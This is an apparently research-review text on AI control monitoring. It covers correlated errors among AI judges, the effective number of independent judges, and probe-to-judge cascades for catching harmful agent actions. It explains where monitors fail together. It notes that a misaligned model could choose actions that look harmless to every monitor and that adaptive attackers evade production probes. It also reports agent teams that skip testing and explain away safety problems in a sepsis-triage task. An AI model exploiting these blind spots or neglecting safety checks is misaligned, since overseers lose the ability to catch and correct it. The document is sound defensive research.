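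Agreement above chance doesn't prove that the models picked up a common flaw in training, though. Exam writers try to make the wrong options tempting, and human candidates fall for the same ones. Some of the hardest legal questions also relied on a document that the models never saw. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on a majority vote, because the models vote for the same wrong answer either way.

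This way of measuring agreement doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts, because two monitors that both pass a harmful action have necessarily given the same wrong answer. For monitors, the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same cases.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that works for both kinds of question. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

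κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. To calculate it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities p and q on the right answer, and every question has m options, it is

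pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (m − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option. For example, two unrelated models that each put 80% probability on the right answer to four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.28. A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would.

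The researchers then had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is justified, because a model that resembles a capable judge is also more likely to be right. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% correct against the Qwen model's 41%.

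Shared errors explain much of this. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones.

This is a worrying result for AI control, because companies often use their own models to monitor their agents. If an agent wrongly concludes that copying customer records is a normal part of a repair, a monitor with similar training may accept the same reasoning. The exam-marking results are only indirect evidence of this, but they are a good reason to test a monitor on the mistakes of the model it will watch.

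### The effective number of judges

When judges' errors are correlated, a panel provides less information than the same number of independent judges would. The panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would provide the same information. The formula for calculating it comes from survey sampling, where statisticians use it for groups of people who tend to answer alike.

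Score each judge 1 on a case if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let φ be the correlation between two judges' scores, averaged over all pairs. If every judge has the same error rate, so that each one's score has variance σ², the average score of k judges has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

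If φ is zero, n equals k. If φ is 1, the judges are always wrong together and n is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, applies the formula to nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the judges had to say whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

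9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, as k grows. The first five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and the other four add only 0.22.

The raw counts show the same overlap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A developer who treats a unanimous verdict as almost certainly correct would therefore be badly overconfident.

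Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers left the effective number of independent judges almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step first made them slightly less independent, raising φ to 0.456. The correlation between two judges from the same company was only about 0.05 higher than between two from different companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.

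But panels from a single model family can be much worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so a panel of any size is worth barely more than one judge. Panels of MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. Mixing families didn't make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

People seem to share fewer mistakes than AI judges do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of the same annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them made was not counted.

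*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, June 2026) reported similar figures for a larger panel, in which 13 openly available models scored chatbot answers from three collections. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on two collections and 0.71 on the third, which would limit the effective number of judges to about 2.0 and 1.4. But these are correlations between scores, and good judges' scores should correlate because they all respond to the quality of the answer. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how many mistakes the judges share. Still, as the formula suggests, the panels' accuracy improved sharply between one judge and three, and hardly at all with a fourth.

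### Panels against their best member

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that correlated errors matter in practice because they largely stopped the panel from being more accurate than a single good judge.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statement follow from a passage? | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| The same task, with other passages | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
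| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently of the others. Some items are harder for everybody, which would make even unconnected judges fail together, so the simulation uses separate error rates for easy, medium and hard items. On the first task, this explained only 7% of the 22-point gap between prediction and reality. Using ten levels of difficulty instead of three explained 13.5%. However, difficulty is measured by how much people disagreed about an item. If an item is easy for people but hard for every language model, the models' shared failure is counted as correlation. This is appropriate for deciding whether to trust the panel, but it doesn't show whether the models failed because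 of similar training or something about the item.

The stable aggregation methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four tasks, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed about 21% on one task but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. Removing a judge was sometimes more effective. On the first task, six of the nine possible removals raised accuracy, by as much as 1.3 points.

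Acharya and colleagues found that aggregation can help when a judge fails completely, for instance by producing output that the software can't read, which then counts as a score of zero. The smallest model did this on a third of the prompts in one multilingual collection. To imitate such failures, the researchers replaced 30% of the scores from three small judges with random extreme values. Combining the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, gave an error about 19% lower than averaging. This protects a panel from one broken judge, but no way of combining scores can correct a mistake that all three judges share.

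The Colombian law test had a similar outcome to the panel of nine. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Equal voting explains part of the gap, because the weakest models were right less than 60% of the time. But 15 models with the same average accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 98% even with equal votes, so shared errors were the main cause.

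Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answer. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. A monitoring system that acts whenever any monitor fires has the same problem. At least one monitor usually flags the harmful case, but nothing distinguishes that flag from the false alarms.

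A panel of judges can do at least as well as its best member even when correlated errors make it worth only a few independent votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The average error correlation among these 21 judges was 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote still agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. Three different models with one prompt each (91.8%) also beat one model with three prompts (89.9%).

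These results are partly circular, though. The researchers accepted 89% of the labels without human review because the panel's majority vote matched the label assigned by the data generator, so the panel was automatically counted as right on those cases. An expert checked 400 of them and found the panel wrong on 12, none of which were among the 100 unanimous cases in the sample. Unanimity was much better evidence of a correct label here than in the panel of nine, perhaps because a product description usually contains the answer and the judges only have to read it carefully.

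### The reply that panels beat the average judge

Defenders of panels can argue that it is unfair to compare a panel with the best single judge. An influential 2024 study of PoLL, a method that averages the scores of several smaller models, found that panels beat the average single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* accepts this result, and its own data support it. On the first task, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, and the majority vote scored 4.5 points higher. In the legal test, the majority vote beat the average model by almost ten points.

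The right comparison depends on whether the developer has cases with known answers that resemble the ones the judge will see later. A developer who has such cases can use them to find the best judge, and should then compare that judge with the panel, ideally on fresh cases, because the top score on any test is partly due to luck. If that judge does as well as the panel, running eight more wastes money.

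A developer without suitable test cases can't identify the best judge, so the average judge's performance is a fair estimate of how well a single chosen judge would do. Developers working on AI control are in a similar position, because they have to test judges on invented cases of harm. A small panel is then a reasonable way to guard against choosing a bad judge, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole system will catch almost everything.

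### Judges that work differently

Most of the judges so far are language models that read a text and write an answer. A judge that works differently might make different mistakes, and two studies from late 2026 tested this.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, used as ordinary AI judges, with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models answered the same 5,003 questions, such as whether an essay met a particular criterion.

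The researchers then picked each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items and the Decider's in 86.5%. If their errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%, even allowing for general habits such as marking too strictly. Using more expensive language models or asking for more reasoning changed the results only a little.

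Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because on the items that several people had rated, the raters disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The two kinds of judge may also be more alike than their designs suggest. The Decider is a modified language model, and some of its training data came from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges. Changing the output format adds fairly little diversity when the training is similar.

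Probes differ more, because they read a model's activations instead of its words. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They measured how often two readers both accepted a false claim, which corresponds to two monitors both missing a harmful case. If the readers accept false claims at rates p and q, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the joint rate is

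pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the covariance from the earlier calculations, written in terms of a correlation. The formula separates two ways a pair of readers can improve, by making fewer errors individually or by sharing fewer of them.

Two models' text answers were both wrong on 13.3% of false claims, and two probes were both wrong on 9.1%. The researchers had adjusted the text answers to match the probes' rate of "true" verdicts, because the unadjusted rate was far too high. Nearly all of the improvement came from individual accuracy, with the first term falling from 9.3% to 5.4% and the second only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.25 for text answers and 0.28 for probes, so the probes were more accurate but not more independent.

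Pairing models from different families did little to lower the joint rate. For one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the joint rate was slightly higher across families than within them. If a developer has to choose between a more accurate second monitor and one from a different company, these results favour the more accurate one.

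More capable judges can make a safer pair even though their mistakes tend to be more alike. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes. The share that both miss is 8.8%. If their successors each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5, that share falls to 5.5%. Someone who assumed the successors' mistakes were independent would calculate 1% and overestimate the pair's safety.

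These figures are for two probes or two text readers. A probe combined with an AI judge, as in OpenAI's layers, could share fewer errors than either pair, but a developer would have to measure this separately.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both readers a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both readers accept both claims, they must share an error. For text answers, after the same adjustment, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, but it often found far fewer of the probes' shared errors. It can't detect errors when both readers give consistent but wrong answers. A developer could try something similar by asking two judges whether an action was authorised and, separately, whether it was unauthorised.

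### From known answers to harmful actions

Spotting a harmful action in an agent's log differs from answering an exam question. Most of the studies above count all errors together, but a monitoring system has to distinguish missed harm from false alarms. Judges could share most of their false alarms but few of their misses, or the reverse.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, come closest to measuring how much judges' misses overlap. They took true statements, changed a number or a name in some of them, and asked three small language models which statements were true. On the altered statements, where every error is a miss, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. This is about the same as the 0.39 for all errors in the panel of nine.

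They also counted how often all three judges missed the same altered statement, leaving out statements that a stronger model couldn't recognise as false. For numbers, this happened in 15.9% of cases, about three times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent. For names, it happened in 3.1% of cases, but this was 18 times the independent rate. The ratio can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the problem. A system that asked for further checks only when the judges disagreed would not have flagged any of these statements.

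If misses by monitors A and B had a correlation of 0.39, the formula would give a joint miss rate of 15.6%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. A alone catches 80% of the harm. If either monitor can raise the alarm, the two together would catch 84%, compared with 92% with independent errors, so B would add 4 points instead of 12.

In these studies, giving the judges better evidence helped more than any change to the panel. When Zhou and Lin supplied a trusted reference text with each statement, the same three judges no longer unanimously missed any of the altered numbers or names. On 190 false scientific claims, unanimous misses fell from 10 to zero, although the judges' misses were still somewhat correlated. A panel of much larger models without references unanimously missed 21 of these claims, more than the small panel did.

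For an agent, a trusted reference might be a record of the files it changed or the permissions it had, as long as the agent couldn't edit that record. A judge that compares the agent's story with such a record needs to rely less on its own sense of what is plausible. But references made the judges worse at rejecting false statements that contradicted themselves. By majority vote, the judges accepted 13.8% of these statements with a reference and 1.3% without one. They may have focused on whether the statement matched the reference and overlooked the contradiction. In a monitoring system, it may help to have one judge compare the log with the record and another check whether the log makes sense on its own.

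Real monitors' misses could overlap less or more than the judges' did in these experiments. The judges on each panel all saw much the same text, whereas monitors in a control protocol can read different things, which might reduce the overlap. But nobody wrote the exam questions to get past these judges. A misaligned model could choose actions that look harmless to every monitor, and the overlap would then be greater than in any of these tests. The experiments justify expecting correlated misses until someone shows otherwise, but not using 0.39, or any other figure from them, for a different set of monitors.

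### AI agents that check less in teams

These calculations all assume that a judge works as carefully in a group as alone. The judges in the panels above voted separately, so none could rely on another. People in groups often leave a problem for somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in AI agents.

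In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that couldn't talk to one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Anthropic models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

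The teams' programs missed more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's catch rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two less capable models. But capability didn't predict the gap in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or testing a team of its copies on a different task, is therefore a poor way to predict how the team will behave.

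To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Team members who noticed a problem were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Accounting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

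| Arrangement | Change in catch rate compared with the plain team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. It hardly affected how much the agents tested, and seems to have worked by making each of them more cautious. Only the combination reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance.

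Several sensible-sounding measures didn't consistently close the gap. The researchers had agents review each other's work, assigned a reviewer to each programmer, and sent everything to the manager for approval. They also told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. In other runs, they told every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. The failure of review is the most relevant result for AI control, since a reviewer who approves or rejects another agent's work does much the same job as a monitor.

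The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap. The researchers assigned the team structures, so they could tell that structure caused the differences, but they only observed how much the agents tested and fixed and did not control it. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The experiments also covered only one company's models, and the teams were building software instead of watching for harm.

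Still, the same thing could happen in a monitoring system if an AI judge is told that a filter has already passed a case, or that a person will review it later. A developer can easily test this by giving the judge the same harmful cases with and without that information. If the judge catches fewer of them when it has the information, the simplest remedy is to withhold it. Giving one judge responsibility for the whole case and the power to stop the agent is closer to what worked in these teams. That judge would still have blind spots, so the other monitors should be able to raise an alarm without its approval.

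## Experiments on cheap monitors that call in expensive ones

In the systems described so far, every monitor examines every case. Developers can usually afford to run a probe this way, but often can't afford to do the same with an AI judge. In a cascade, a cheap monitor examines every case and passes some to a more expensive one. Experiments show that cascades can cut the cost of monitoring by a factor of ten or more with little or no loss of accuracy. Their main weakness is that the expensive monitor never examines harmful cases that the cheap one confidently clears.

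### How a two-stage cascade works

Take the agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day, 20 of them harmful. A probe scores every task, and the developer sets two thresholds. Tasks that score below the lower threshold go ahead, and tasks that score above the upper one raise an alarm. An AI judge reads everything in between, and its verdict decides. In this invented example, the probe sorts the day's tasks as follows:

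| Probe's score | Harmful tasks (of 20) | Harmless tasks (of 9,980) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 9,476 | Task goes ahead |
| Middle | 12 | 499 | AI judge decides |
| High | 6 | 5 | Alarm |

Suppose the judge flags 90% of the harmful tasks it receives and 4% of the harmless ones. It then adds about 11 catches and 20 false alarms to the probe's 6 catches and 5 false alarms. The cascade catches 84% of the harmful tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%.

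The system can skip the judge when the judge's verdict wouldn't change the decision, and the likelihood-ratio rule from detection theory shows when that is. Suppose the system should raise an alarm when the combined ratio is above 50. A flag from this judge multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.04, or 22.5, and no flag multiplies it by 0.10/0.96, or about 0.104. A flag can't raise the ratio to 50 if the probe's score alone gives a ratio below 2.2, and the absence of a flag can't lower it to 50 if the score gives a ratio above 480, so the judge matters only between those two values. This calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent and that the probe's scores can be trusted, and most problems with cascades come from the second assumption.

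Simpler cascades use one threshold. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In confirmation, the expensive monitor checks only what the cheap one flags, and both must agree before the system acts. In screening, the expensive monitor checks only what the cheap one clears, and a flag from either is enough for the system to act. Confirmation costs little when flags are rare, but it can't catch anything the cheap monitor missed. Screening can catch those misses, but the expensive monitor has to read almost all the traffic. The paper warns that an earlier implementation paired the detections of screening with the costs of confirmation, a combination no real system could achieve.

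When the expensive monitor has to confirm the cheap one's flags, it can also overrule correct ones. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) tested a safety filter for medical AI agents in which a language model overturned seven correct flags this way. With two thresholds, the cascade let the cheap classifier's confident flags stand and sent only 1.9% to 6.2% of queries to the language model. It classified 99.4% to 99.7% of all queries correctly, compared with 98.9% for the cheap classifier alone and 99.2% for the language model alone. The test had about 1,000 queries, so the cascade made two to five fewer errors than the language model alone. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the cascade reduces calls to the language model than that it improves accuracy.

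### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ be the cost of running the cheap monitor on one case, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and p the share of cases passed on. Then

expected cost per case = c₁ + p × c₂

The share passed on depends on the base rate π, the share H of harmful cases that go to the expensive monitor, and the share N of harmless ones that do:

p = πH + (1 − π)N

In the example, p is 0.002 × 0.60 + 0.998 × 0.05, or 5.1%. If the probe costs 0.01 cents per task and the judge costs two cents, the average cost is about 0.11 cents. The developer pays about $11 a day, compared with $200 for running the judge on every task.

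Of the 511 tasks that reach the judge, 499 are harmless. When harm is rare, N almost entirely determines how much computing a cascade uses, so rarity alone doesn't guarantee that it uses little. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a study of factory inspection, gives the same formula for p. Only 8% of its images showed a defect, but false alarms made up 85% of what the first stage passed on, and the cascade saved only 5.1% of the computing.

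The first monitor in a cascade can also be too expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping users with weapons of mass destruction. In an early version, the first classifier cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the pair cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that, so passing on fewer cases would have saved little.

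The researchers then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The formula predicts compute use of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction they report. They also report a fortyfold reduction from Anthropic's older single classifier, but part of that came from a second classifier that needed less compute and from other engineering improvements.

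A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses what the watched model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In an earlier Anthropic paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the watched model.

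*Constitutional Classifiers++* also provides some evidence that a probe and a text-reading classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 conversations in which testers had sought harmful information, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also missed less harm than averaging the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. When the production system passes a case on to the classifier, the final score is 55% probe and 45% classifier.

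### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed public study of probes in a commercial product comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary questions about security or code. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it provides no direct evidence about a misaligned model's own actions.

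The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. The researchers left out long prompts because including them made training 22 times as expensive. The test had nine parts. Four contained harmless prompts, including everyday traffic and legitimate security questions, and five contained harmful ones. Some test prompts were extremely long, with a request placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

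Ordinary probes failed almost completely on the long prompts:

| Monitor | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that takes a weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
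| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A harmful request of fifty tokens hardly changes an average over 900,000 tokens. A probe that takes the maximum score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a misleading token with a high score. A probe that averages scores over short stretches and then takes the highest average was a good compromise, and the researchers selected it for their cascade.

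The weighted error rate used to compare the monitors gives the false alarm rate on everyday traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 6.18% for the probe that averages over all tokens. Despite these low figures, Flash missed between 6% and 21% of harmful prompts, depending on the test set, and the selected probe missed between 2% and 42%.

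In the cascade, the probe classified the prompts with extreme scores and Flash classified the rest. To choose the thresholds, the researchers started with a system that sends every prompt to Flash, then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range. Suppose clearing the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts adds one error, and flagging the 100 highest-scoring prompts also adds one. The low end then saves ten times as many calls to Flash per added error, so those prompts should be reassigned first. Repeating this comparison gives the best pair of thresholds for any budget. The probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, and using it for those prompts reduces both errors and calls to Flash.

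The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the confidence intervals for most settings overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the cascade is more accurate. It gives much stronger evidence that a developer can save most of the money without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

Even the size of the saving is a little unclear. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their best cascade sends 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another that it sends about 3%. If every prompt cost the same to judge, the cascade would be about 12 or 33 times cheaper than running Flash on every prompt. The fiftyfold figure may come from a setting that sends Flash fewer prompts, or shorter ones.

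Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger and more expensive judge, gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Pro missed more harmful prompts than Flash on these tests.

Google has used the findings in probes that now run in Gemini. But the researchers write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which people learn from failed attempts and adjust their requests to get past the monitor.

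### Passing on the cases the probe is least sure of

The thresholds in these cascades depend on how far the probe's score is from a decision. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested another version of this idea in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes were meant to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. A conversation the probe flags deserves attention but may not be harmful.

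The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, which GPT-4o had labelled. They removed ambiguous cases and balanced each dataset so that half the conversations were high-stakes. They measured performance mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The best probes averaged more than 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models that need roughly a million times as much computation.

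AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe is too weak to act alone where false alarms affect users. It is more useful as a filter, where a false alarm only uses some extra computing. The probe also made some silly mistakes, such as flagging a question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors. It stopped flagging the question when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

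The researchers built the cascade by ranking all the conversations by the probe's score and sending the k% closest to the median to a language model. For those conversations, they averaged the two scores. They used the median because the probe's scores weren't reliable as probabilities, so a score of 0.5 didn't mean that the probe was uncertain. With one fine-tuned model, sending the 40% of conversations nearest the median worked as well as sending all of them. In general, cascades matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. Adding a language model that was worse than the probe still helped, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The cascade didn't beat the strongest language model, though.

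The median rule suits these tests better than it would suit real traffic. In a dataset where half the cases are positive, the median is near the boundary between positive and negative cases, but in the example with 20 harmful tasks out of 10,000, the median task is plainly harmless. If the middle 10% went to the judge, it would get the tasks ranked 4,501 to 5,500, and any decent probe would rank nearly all the harmful tasks far above those. A developer would have to centre the band on the alarm threshold instead. The rule also requires scores for a whole batch before it can pass anything on, so it can't help stop an agent in the middle of a task.

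The extra analysis doesn't have to come from another model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a single probe that does more work when it is unsure. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each activation zᵢ by a weight and adds up the results. Theirs can add products of two activations, then of three, and so on up to five:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The researchers trained these terms one order at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the probe's output is usable after any order. After each order, the system converts s into a probability and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, it stops at a probability of 0.93 but continues to the next order at 0.6.

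On a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the version that stops early did about as well as the full one, and on average it used only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. But the full version's F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's, depending on the model. Adding terms didn't always improve the results.

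*D²-Monitor* (2026) measures doubt differently, by counting how many of a simple probe's scores are close to the decision boundary. It monitors diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over many steps, and the probe scores every step. If too many scores are close to the boundary, the system sends the stretch containing those steps to a more complex probe. A case whose score stays near the boundary for ten steps is probably harder than one whose score crosses it quickly, and a single final score wouldn't show the difference.

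### Passing on the cases where a second opinion would help

A probe's uncertainty is an imperfect reason to call a judge. The judge may be just as unsure, or wrong, and then the call wastes money or makes the result worse. A probe can also be confident and wrong. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) therefore send the judge the cases where they expect it to improve the answer.

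They call the improvement the delegation value. For a case x whose correct label is y,

v(x, y) = P_judge(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

The value of calling the judge is the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer minus the probability that the probe assigns to it. If the probe assigns 30% to the right answer and the judge assigns 90%, the value is +0.6. If the judge instead assigns 10%, the value is −0.2 and the call does harm.

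Two of the paper's cases show how delegation value differs from uncertainty. In one, the probe confidently rated a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes, while the judge correctly rated it as high-stakes. The delegation value was +1.00, but the case ranked only 100th for uncertainty in a batch of 128, so a system that sent the most uncertain 20% of cases to the judge would not have sent this one. The other case was a routine scan report, which the probe correctly scored at 0.051. Because that score was near the median, the report ranked 24th for uncertainty and went to the judge, which got it wrong. Its delegation value was −0.95.

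Calculating v requires the correct label, which isn't available for a new case. The researchers ran the safety probe and the judge on labelled cases, calculated v for each, and trained a second probe to predict v from the model's activations. In use, the system calls the judge if the predicted v is above a threshold λ, and replaces the safety probe's score with the judge's.

The last step is to choose λ on held-out data, labelled cases that played no part in training. The researchers use some of these cases to find promising thresholds and test those thresholds on the rest. For a budget limit, they start with the most cautious threshold and calculate how likely the observed number of calls would be if the true share of calls were over the limit. If that is improbable enough, they accept the threshold and try a less cautious one, stopping at the first that fails.

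With 500 test cases, a 30% budget and 90% confidence, for example, a threshold passes only if it sends on at most 136 cases, or about 27%. The gap between 27% and 30% is a margin for bad luck in the sample. The result is a guarantee that

Pr(true share of calls ≤ budget) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, 10% in this example. The same method can guarantee a maximum error rate instead and then look for the threshold with the fewest calls.

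Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of the datasets from the high-stakes study. With a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as the strong judge and a 35% budget, it beat McKenzie and colleagues' median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) and 2.8 points of accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing better which cases to delegate, since the gains were still 3.8 and 2.8 points when the researchers used predicted delegation value but filled a fixed quota, as the median rule does.

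The method helped more with a weak judge, a one-billion-parameter model whose scores were on average worse than the probe's on all four datasets. At the same budget, the gains were 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy, and the method still picked out cases where the judge was better. It also stopped calling the judge when further calls would not help. With an 80% budget, it used only about 35%, while the median rule used the full 80%.

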